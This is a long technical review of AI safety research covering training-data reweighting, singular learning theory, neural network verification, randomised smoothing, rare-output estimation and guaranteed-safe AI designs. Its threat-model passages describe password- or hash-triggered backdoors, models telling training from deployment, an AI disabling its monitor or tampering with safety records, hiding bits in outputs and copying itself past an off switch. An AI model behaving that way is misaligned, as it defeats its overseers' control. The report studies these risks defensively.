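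The researchers calculated new weights for about 74,500 pairs of answers in the training data and retrained the model. On questions where the wrong answer was longer or more elaborately formatted, its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% (guessing would give 50%). On questions where the right answer was the more elaborate one, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers intended some loss on these easier questions, because the old model's bias had helped it get them right.

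Patterning also had a serious side effect. On the benchmark's easier requests about sensitive topics that a model should answer rather than refuse, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. Patterning had reduced the weight of these pairs, partly because the preferred answer was longer. Restoring their normal weight undid about two-thirds of the damage.

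They then specified the desired change separately for each subject, using 15 measurements instead of three. This limited the fall to 1.7 percentage points, but the gain on the hard questions shrank from 14.2 to 10.2 points and performance on a separate benchmark fell by 4.3 points. Patterning did roughly what the researchers specified, but they had to run tests to find out what they had left out.

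The weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also improved accuracy on the hard questions for other models in the same family, by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one. For a model from a different family, Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points. If weights calculated on small models also work on much larger models in the same family, developers could use them to adjust the training data for a powerful model before training it.

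However, the theory did not predict these gains. The formula holds for very small changes to the data, but here the changes were so large that about 5% of the weights became negative, and the researchers reversed which answer counted as better in those pairs. They tried several targets and sizes of change, and chose between them using the same benchmarks they report. They describe the method's success with changes this large as an empirical finding.

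### Are the measurements right?

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran an independent check on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They removed parts of the model and observed the effect to identify which parts help it match brackets. Then they estimated λ for each of 144 parts to see whether those that mattered most were also the most tightly constrained.

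The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial bracket strings (1 would be perfect agreement) but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, though the researchers had not identified the relevant parts there. During training, changes in a part's geometry also correlated with changes in its importance, at about 0.5, but much of this correlation came from a trend that the whole model shared.

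Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ. At standard settings, the noise moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the trained model. When they kept the noise small enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature explained nearly all of the result. The number of constrained directions also kept growing as they made the measurement more sensitive. Researchers may therefore be unable to estimate a single definite λ for a real language model, which makes it hard to use in the free-energy formula.

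Other groups have applied these methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters. The methods may still detect useful changes during training, but that is a weaker claim than saying they measure the quantity in Watanabe's theorem.

### Does gradient training follow the Bayesian rule?

The free-energy formula is about Bayesian inference, while developers train networks by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet say the link between the two is a hypothesis rather than a theorem. Their experiments give it some support, because changes they derived from the Bayesian theory usually had the predicted effect on gradient training. *You Are What You Eat* also cites work by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that memorised. The formula predicts this order as data increase.

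But gradient training also depends on things that do not appear in the formula, such as the learning rate η. In the one-parameter example at the start of this report, with loss (2θ − 6)², each step multiplies the distance from the correct value by 1 − 8η. If η is above 0.25, the distance grows and training diverges. In general, training becomes unstable along a direction when the curvature in that direction exceeds 2/η (the curvature in the example is 8). Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which the largest curvature rises to about 2/η during training and then stays near it. A higher learning rate therefore pushes a network towards flatter regions. Flatter regions often have a lower λ, so this resembles the Bayesian preference, but its strength depends on the learning rate, which Bayesian inference doesn't have.

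The bracket experiment also fits the hypothesis imperfectly. Both rules achieved zero training loss, so with 100,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ should make one rule 100,000 times as likely as the other. Yet networks trained on the same original data learned different rules, depending on their random starting weights and the order of the examples. Unless the two values of λ were almost equal, gradient training was not producing solutions with the Bayesian probabilities.

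Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the usual formula assumes independent examples from a fixed source, whereas an agent's actions affect the data it learns from. *You Are What You Eat* lists this as a challenge that any theory of data and structure must meet.

### Which safety traits are averages?

A theory of averages has the best chance of predicting traits that affect many ordinary outputs, such as how often a model flatters users, refuses harmless requests or prefers long answers. Developers can measure these traits on thousands of examples, and patterning has already changed one of them in a reward model.

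Rare behaviour is much harder to predict, for a reason that follows from the free-energy formula. In the earlier example, an administrator's password is within reach in one training task in 100 million. Suppose that misusing it adds 5 to the loss on that task, which raises the average loss by only 5 × 10⁻⁸. If learning to leave the password alone increases λ by 1, Bayesian inference will favour the model that misuses it until there have been about 400 million training tasks. If it increases λ by 10, that number rises to about 4.4 billion. If such a task never appears in training, misuse adds nothing to the loss, so the data do not directly favour either model.

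Some rare behaviour may still be predictable because it comes from a general trait. In experiments by Owain Evans and others, small changes to training data made models broadly malicious, which suggests that one underlying change can affect behaviour in many situations. Resolution plans to study whether a few general traits describe much of a model's behaviour. If honesty were one of them, researchers might measure it in ordinary conversations and predict what the model would do with real power. This approach would fail if the model had a hidden exception, such as being dishonest only when it sees a particular password, because the exception could leave the average honesty measured in ordinary conversations almost unchanged.

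UK AISI has asked outside researchers which large-scale measurements distinguish one training outcome from another, such as harmless tool use from deceptive tendencies. It suggests the loss and λ as candidates. Until someone has an answer, developers might have a theory that predicts λ very accurately and still not know whether the model is safe.

### What a successful prediction would look like

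The alignment experiments described earlier offer a natural test for a theory of training. In Anthropic's experiments, training on advice about ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on a much larger set of examples that more closely resembled the evaluation, but researchers discovered this only by training the models. A successful theory would have ranked the datasets beforehand, using only the data, the training method and measurements on smaller models.

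For a fair test, theorists would publish their predictions before training began and say how large an error would count against the theory. The models would need to score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently in unfamiliar situations, as the bracket networks did. The theory would also have to beat simple guesses, such as that the data most similar to the test will work best. Anthropic's result shows that this guess can be wrong.

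A theory should also predict how individual training runs will turn out. Even if it correctly predicts that 90% of runs will produce an honest model, a developer that trains its largest model only once still has a 10% chance of getting a dishonest one. Researchers would therefore need to identify the outcome during training, early enough to stop or change the run.

Finally, the theory would have to work on models much larger than those used to develop it. Scaling laws have done this for loss and μP for learning rates, and patterning has done it for a stylistic bias, going from 9 billion to 27 billion parameters. No comparable result exists for honesty or willingness to accept correction. Even after many successes on systems whose behaviour people could check, a prediction about a superintelligent system would be an extrapolation. Resolution does not aim to prove guarantees for neural networks.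 Its hope is that singular learning theory will show when and where to intervene in training, with other methods likely needed to decide what behaviour to train for.

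## Can anything be proved about one particular trained network?

Developers can analyse a trained network even if they could not predict how training would turn out. Its weights are fixed numbers, and its output is calculated from them and the input by arithmetic. A precise statement about the output is therefore a mathematical claim, which a computer may be able to prove or refute.

### A proof by cases

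Many networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Here is a network with two of them:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the claim to prove is that f is never negative.

The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest values that each part of the calculation could have. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit's output does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a range for f of −1 to 2. This range is valid but too loose to prove the claim. For f to equal −1, the first unit would have to output 0 while the second output 1, and no input makes both happen.

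A better method tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Replacing the second unit with this line shows that f is at least x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2, and therefore at least −1/2, which is closer but still not enough.

Two cases complete the proof. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second unit passes on its input, so f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Otherwise, the second unit outputs zero, so f = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative.

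Each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so k such units may require checking 2^k cases. With 300 units, that is more than 10⁹⁰. The best tools therefore compute straight-line bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

No known method avoids this problem on every network. Guy Katz and colleagues, who created Reluplex, proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. (Here "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

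One of these problems is 3-SAT, which involves deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy every condition in a list, such as "A or B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes ReLU(1 − A − B − C) outputs 0 when that condition holds and 1 when it fails. Adding up one such unit per condition gives a network whose output is zero only when every condition holds, and a few more units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the output never reaches zero would prove that the 3-SAT problem has no solution.

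### What current tools can verify

Verification tools have improved on more ordinary networks, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. One standard benchmark uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. At the 2026 verification competition, three tools settled all 186 claims about these networks, within a limit of about two minutes per claim.

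*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, came second and settled 92%. AI may therefore already be speeding up work on verification.

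The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 claims about it. Transformers were harder: the winner settled only 123 of 200 claims about two small image classifiers of this type, with 100 seconds allowed per claim. Each had at most 76,000 parameters. The largest language models have over ten million times as many parameters as these two.

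Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 claims. It is hard to know whether to believe this, because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty tools. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks and one result from the winner. A verifier is a program and can have bugs, so the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

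When a network has only a few inputs, a proof can cover every situation its designers describe. One benchmark contains safety certificates for simple control tasks, in which two to six numbers describe the machine's state. Three tools settled all 12 claims about these certificates.

Language is much harder to work with. In another benchmark, small networks sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and took the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. The best tools proved that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box for 418 boxes and found counterexamples for the other 662. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and a proof for one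 box doesn't cover a rewording that falls outside it.

Training a network to be easier to verify can also make it less accurate. One network trained this way on the CIFAR10 photographs classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% that no change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value would produce a mistake. Another, trained to withstand changes four times as large, classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

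### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on networks too large for splitting into cases, because it never looks inside them. Developers add random noise to an image many times, run the classifier on each noisy copy, and use the most common answer. This vote acts as a new classifier. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 how far anyone can alter the original image without changing the result of the vote. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has probability p (more than one half), the certified radius is:

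R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a fraction p of the bell curve to lie below it. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and altering the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the cloud's path. Only 1% of the copies start beyond the boundary, so it is 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.16, from the cloud's centre. The vote can't change until half the copies are beyond the boundary, which happens when the centre has moved 1.16 and reached it.

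That distance is small. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Turning one pixel of a colour image from black to white changes three values by 1 each, a distance of about 1.73, so the certificate doesn't cover even that change. An attacker who spread the change evenly over an image with 150,528 values could change each value by less than one of the 255 standard steps in brightness while staying within the certified distance.

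Developers have to estimate p from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, developers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to about 1.9. More noise would increase the radius but make the images harder to recognise. The certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original classifier.

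### What robustness to small changes leaves out

Certificates of this kind usually start from an input whose correct answer is known and show that the network gives the same answer for nearby inputs. They don't help with inputs unlike any of the examples, and an AI's first chance to disable its monitoring will probably differ from its tests by more than a slight change in some pixels.

Robustness also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model that sabotages a task in the same way after every small change to its instructions is perfectly robust. For text, it is unclear what counts as a small change, because adding "not" can reverse an instruction. A verifier could in principle prove that a model never causes harm, but someone would first have to define harm mathematically.

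### Proofs that use an explanation

Most verification tools treat a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. Understanding what a network is doing might let researchers prove more about it with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on very small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 such models from different random starting weights and wrote 102 proof strategies. The models were right about 99.9% of the time on average.

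There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. The researchers also worked out how the models solve the task. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This explanation makes shorter proofs possible. For example, the researchers proved that if a model gets certain sequences with at most three different numbers right, it must also get related sequences with four right. The strategies compare as follows:

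| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model but gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger when the explanation matched the model more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should allow a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof.

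The guarantees cover all possible inputs, not just those near a few examples, but they apply only to average accuracy, so a guarantee of 95.3% still allows mistakes on nearly 800,000 sequences.

The main obstacle to applying this to larger models is what Gross and colleagues call "structureless noise". An explanation never matches a network exactly, and the leftover parts look random. A proof has to allow for these small errors combining in the worst possible way. For example, 10,000 errors of up to 0.01 in either direction could add up to 100, although they would usually add up to about 1 if their signs were random and unrelated. In one part of the models, the worst-case limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. These models had only one layer, and errors can grow with each further layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that when errors don't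 grow, there is often no short explanation of why. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about the typical case.

### Estimating without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work by Gross and colleagues, is trying to develop such arguments, which it calls heuristic arguments. They use a network's internals to estimate what it will do, and researchers can revise the estimate when they notice something new. They usually start from the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

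A heuristic argument starts from a typical combination of outputs, rather than the worst combination, as interval arithmetic does. For example, suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ to the network f are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone who knows how often each unit produces each output, but treats the two units as independent, will estimate that f is negative 1/24 of the time, or about 4%. If they then notice that both units use the same inputs, they can correct the estimate to zero.

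In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random text from eight sources, such as strings of Spanish words, and looked for next tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model about four billion times. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for the model to be likely to produce the token even once.

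The method based on independence splits the model's final internal state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It then pairs every observed first part with every observed second part, so the 65,000 runs yield about four billion artificial states. The estimate is the fraction of these states that would produce the rare token.

This method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs likely to trigger the token. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the first method because it doesn't have to find a triggering input, and some are practically impossible to find. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled summary) of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash will appear.

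*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no triggering input, so its estimate was zero. The other method often overestimated rare events, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Wu and Hilton's experiments also covered only single tokens, whereas harm from an AI agent would probably involve a long series of actions.

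### Beating random sampling

In 2025, Eric Neyman and colleagues at ARC conjectured that researchers can always predict a network's average behaviour at least as efficiently by analysing its internals as by running it on samples, provided they also know how training produced the weights.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence so far. It studies simple, untrained networks with random weights. The method starts with a description of all the inputs (their averages, how they vary together, and finer details of their distribution) and calculates how each layer changes this description, without running any input through the network. For instance, if a ReLU receives values from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000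 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

When networks with 256 units per layer had two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were about 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%.

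Wu and colleagues also prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, the method reaches a given small error faster than sampling, and that its advantage grows in proportion to the number of units per layer. The theorem covers a class of units that excludes ReLUs. It bounds the error averaged over all random choices of weights, so it doesn't guarantee the estimate for any particular network. A network with random weights does nothing useful, and extending the method to trained networks remains an open problem.

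Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and explained its plan in *Returning to ARC*. ARC wants to explain why a network does well in training, use the explanation to predict when the network will behave differently, and then train it not to. For example, the explanation might show that a model tells the truth only because it detects that it is in training. Christiano thinks it very likely that every surprising behaviour of a network has an explanation. The plan also requires that explanations be not much harder to find than the behaviour was, which he thinks is less likely than not.

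People couldn't write such explanations by hand for a model with trillions of parameters, so ARC hopes to find them by gradient descent. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes how this might avoid having to explain every fact about the world. For example, an explanation could take it as given that "Obama" often follows "Barack", to the extent that the network had learned this as a plain fact.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

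### What if a network has been shaped to defeat the estimate?

The presumption of independence is reasonable for random weights, because nothing makes the errors correlated, but training might. Suppose a model causes harm only when two internal signals are active together, and each is active on one input in a million. Presuming independence gives an estimate of harm on one input in a trillion. But if training has made both signals respond only to the same password, harm occurs on one input in a million, which is a million times more often than estimated.

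Using the estimates to improve a model could make this worse. Suppose developers train 100 versions of a model, and each causes harm on one input in a million. Their estimate is right for 99 versions but 1,000 times too low for the other. If they deploy the version with the lowest estimate, they will choose the one whose risk they underestimated. Wu and Hilton suggest training models directly to lower the estimated probability of harm, and this training would search through far more than 100 versions. Developers could check the result with a second estimation method that wasn't used in training, but this would fail if both methods made the same errors.

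An exact proof doesn't have this weakness. The proof that f is never negative holds no matter who chose the weights or why. The test with 299 road signs also works for any finished classifier. Heuristic arguments lack this protection, but they are meant to cover events too rare to sample and networks too large to verify.

Wu and colleagues expect that a reliable estimate for a trained or rigged network will require a record of how its weights were chosen. Developers have such a record for their own models, though using it would be a huge task. Someone who had secretly planted a trigger would not provide an honest record, and some triggers may be practically impossible to find.

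An unproved estimate can still be useful, because a high one gives developers a reason to delay a release and look for the cause. A low estimate is only as convincing as the method's record on deliberately rigged networks. Developers could build that record by having one team hide triggers in models and another try to detect them, but a method that works against human opponents might not work against a superintelligent one.

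An accurate estimate of how often a model fails on random inputs can also mislead if people choose the inputs. Suppose a model obeys harmful orders only when the hash of its prompt equals one particular value out of 2²⁵⁶. A random prompt has about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching, and a heuristic argument could estimate that correctly. But whoever planted the trigger may have picked a prompt first and calculated its hash, and can then use that prompt at any time.

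## Can the system around a network be proved safe instead?

Developers might not need to explain a network's weights if they could restrict what its outputs can do. They would put a checking program between the network and the outside world and prove that it blocks every unsafe action. A hidden trigger could still make the network propose something harmful, but the proposal would have no effect unless the checker approved it.

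### A gatekeeper for actions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically what could happen after each possible output. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or at least that the chance it doesn't is below some limit.

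For example, a neural network might steer a delivery robot. The specification might require that the robot never touch a person while it is moving. The world model might put people's top speed at 3 metres per second, the robot's at 1, and the robot's stopping time at half a second. The robot and a person can then get at most 2 metres closer to each other while the robot stops. So when the network proposes a short move, the verifier approves it only if everyone would still be more than 2 metres away at the end, whichever way they walked. Otherwise a simple backup program applies the brakes.

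The proof shows that the backup program can always take over in time, whatever the network proposes. It doesn't show that the network drives well. Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on such systems, describes a similar arrangement in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that a world model may be much easier to understand than the network it constrains. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. The researchers grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three grades as strong guarantees. A verifier at the lowest of these three grades can measure how much a finite search has left unchecked, and one at the highest produces a proof short enough for people to read.

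Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to cover the sensors, memory and processors too, so that an attacker can't bypass them by exploiting the hardware. They also suggest replacing networks with ordinary code where possible. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program to do the same. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. A language model's abilities would be much harder to write out as code.

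### When theories disagree about the danger

The robot's world model needs only a few numbers. In more complicated settings, several theories may fit the data but disagree about whether an action is safe. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how cautious a verifier should be in that case.

Suppose an AI proposes raising the pressure in a water pipe, and the operators accept at most a 5% chance that it bursts. Three theories remain after an inspection. Each has a weight, which is its probability given the data:

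| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of a burst | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe is sound | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| The pipe is worn | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| The pipe is cracked | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The average prediction is the sum of the last column, about 0.019, so a verifier that used the average would allow the action. But if the pipe is cracked, it will almost certainly burst.

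Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. The verifier ranks the theories from highest weight to lowest and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. It blocks the action if any theory it keeps predicts a risk above the limit. It keeps the cracked-pipe theory only if α is at most 0.02. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three theories and blocks the action because the cracked-pipe theory predicts a risk of 0.9. With α = 0.05, it drops the cracked-pipe theory and allows the action because the highest remaining prediction is 0.01.

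The guarantee holds because data rarely make a true theory look very improbable. The chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its starting weight is at most δ. So if α is less than δ times that starting weight, the verifier keeps the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest risk predicted by any theory it keeps is at least the true risk.

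Unlike most generalisation bounds, this result doesn't need independent data, so it can cover an agent whose actions affect what it observes later. It also limits the risk of each individual action instead of the average over many.

If the data points are independent, the verifier doesn't need α. It uses the prediction of the theory with the highest weight × chance, here the cracked-pipe theory. This is safe once there is enough data, but we can't tell from the theorem how much is enough.

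Both results assume that the true theory is among those the verifier considers. To choose α, someone must also know roughly how much weight the true theory had at the start. In the pipe example, α = 0.01 gives 95% confidence only if that weight was more than 0.2.

### The price of caution

If the pipe is sound, which is 90% likely, the cautious rule has blocked a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues measured this drawback in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The most rewarding options therefore tended to be the most dangerous.

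The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 choices for each version of the rule. When α was close to 0, the verifier rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. It rejected very little when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as using the average prediction. There were 1,024 theories with equal starting weights, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α that low, almost any theory that the data hadn't firmly ruled out could block an action. A realistic model of the world would involve far more theories.

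Nobody can calculate exact weights for that many theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to estimate them. They list the resulting errors as an open problem, because an agent might learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates.

Caution may be worth its drawbacks when an AI could tamper with its own safety records. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm, while another predicts only recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories. An AI relying on the recorded-harm theory might treat disabling the recorder as harmless. With a small enough α, the verifier keeps both theories and blocks the tampering if the actual-harm theory classifies it as harmful.

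### A predictor without goals

A network that estimates risks could itself be dangerous if it had goals, since it might approve actions that served them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would predict events without trying to influence them. The nonprofit LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, is now developing it.

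The design changes both the data and the training. The predictor learns that a particular person wrote a sentence such as "this drug is safe", rather than learning to imitate the sentence, and it separately estimates whether the drug is safe. Training rewards it only for explaining a fixed set of data, not for what happens after someone uses its answers.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that such training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that could cause a specified harm even with its own risk estimates acting as a guardrail:

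chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the danger on 30 separate questions. If a random predictor had an independent 1/10 chance of doing so on each question, R would be 10⁻³⁰. Even if training multiplied this probability by a million, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be only 10⁻²⁴.

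But the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the safety case depends on whether both are small. One learned trait, such as a preference for the plan succeeding, could produce all 30 errors at once. Training might then make dangerous predictors far more common than the calculation suggests. The broadly malicious models in Owain Evans's experiments show that errors in many situations can share a cause. However, those models had learned by imitating people, which Scientist AI is supposed to avoid, so they are only indirect evidence against it. Bengio and colleagues also reply that their training never rewards a predictor for steering events, and that coordinated errors would raise its loss.

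LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues set out what converting ordinary text into suitable data must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

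Other LawZero experiments suggest why the training method matters. According to LawZero's *Research*, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify which sentence they were processing when researchers disturbed their internal activity. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. A model that can do this might be able to tell training from real use.

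The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test the main components of Scientist AI at scale.

### Who can define harm?

A verifier can only enforce the specification it is given. "Never touch a person while moving" is precise, but "never give harmful advice" isn't, because the same advice can help one person and hurt another. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm may work in ordinary conditions but fail once a capable AI searches for ways to score well on it. Developers could try to infer what people want from their behaviour, but different preferences can lead to the same behaviour, so even unlimited data may not show which preferences people have.

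It is also hard to specify that a system must not damage anything else. A programmer can prove that a program does its own job correctly. But a commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asks how anyone could prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in some other computer on the internet. The messages it sends might each be normal and cause harm only in combination. The proof would need a description of every system the program might affect.

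Scientist AI would let people describe harm in ordinary language and ask how likely it is, so they wouldn't have to write a formal definition by hand. But Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false. They don't guarantee that the predictor would correctly answer a disputed moral question.

An output can also meet its specification and still carry a hidden message. If a factory schedule has 1,000 equally good versions, an AI that chooses among them can encode about 10 bits in each choice. A specification that allowed only one correct schedule would prevent this, but few useful tasks have a single correct answer.

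Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other safety methods also need a definition of what the AI should do. They expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two specifications conflict. People would still have to decide which one they wanted.

### The model and the world

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Verification could rule out certain bugs, but not a broken transistor or a failed parachute. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

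Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus harmless, researchers would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the requirements for such proofs to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

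Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. The robot's model doesn't predict where anyone will walk, but it is correct if nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't.

This is a good answer for the robot, although the robot might never be able to move in a crowd. The answer is much weaker for an AI that talks to people. A commenter on Ammann's essay asks how anyone would overapproximate human psychology. A model that allows for every possible reaction to a message will include disastrous ones, so the verifier will block nearly everything. If the model leaves some reactions out, a superintelligent system might find a message that causes one of them.

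Errors in the model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof covers n steps, the real system will be safe with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, this is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. They therefore suggest using short-term approvals and monitoring the system for anything the model ruled out. If the monitor detects a mismatch, a backup takes over.

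Monitoring is useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model being correct and the monitor checks whether it is. One commenter on Ammann's essay overlooks this in objecting that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. A more serious limitation is that a backup needs a safe state to return to. A robot can reach one by braking, but a system that sends messages can't take one back after someone has read it.

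### Narrower targets

These objections are weakest for well-defined engineering tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make any pathogen on a given list. Proving this doesn't require simulating a human body, but the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous new virus that isn't on the list.

They also suggest AI chips with a time limit or a remote off switch. This directly addresses one part of controllability, because "stop computing when the permit expires" is far easier to define than "do no harm". But these controls wouldn't help if the AI had copied itself to other hardware or persuaded someone to renew the permit.

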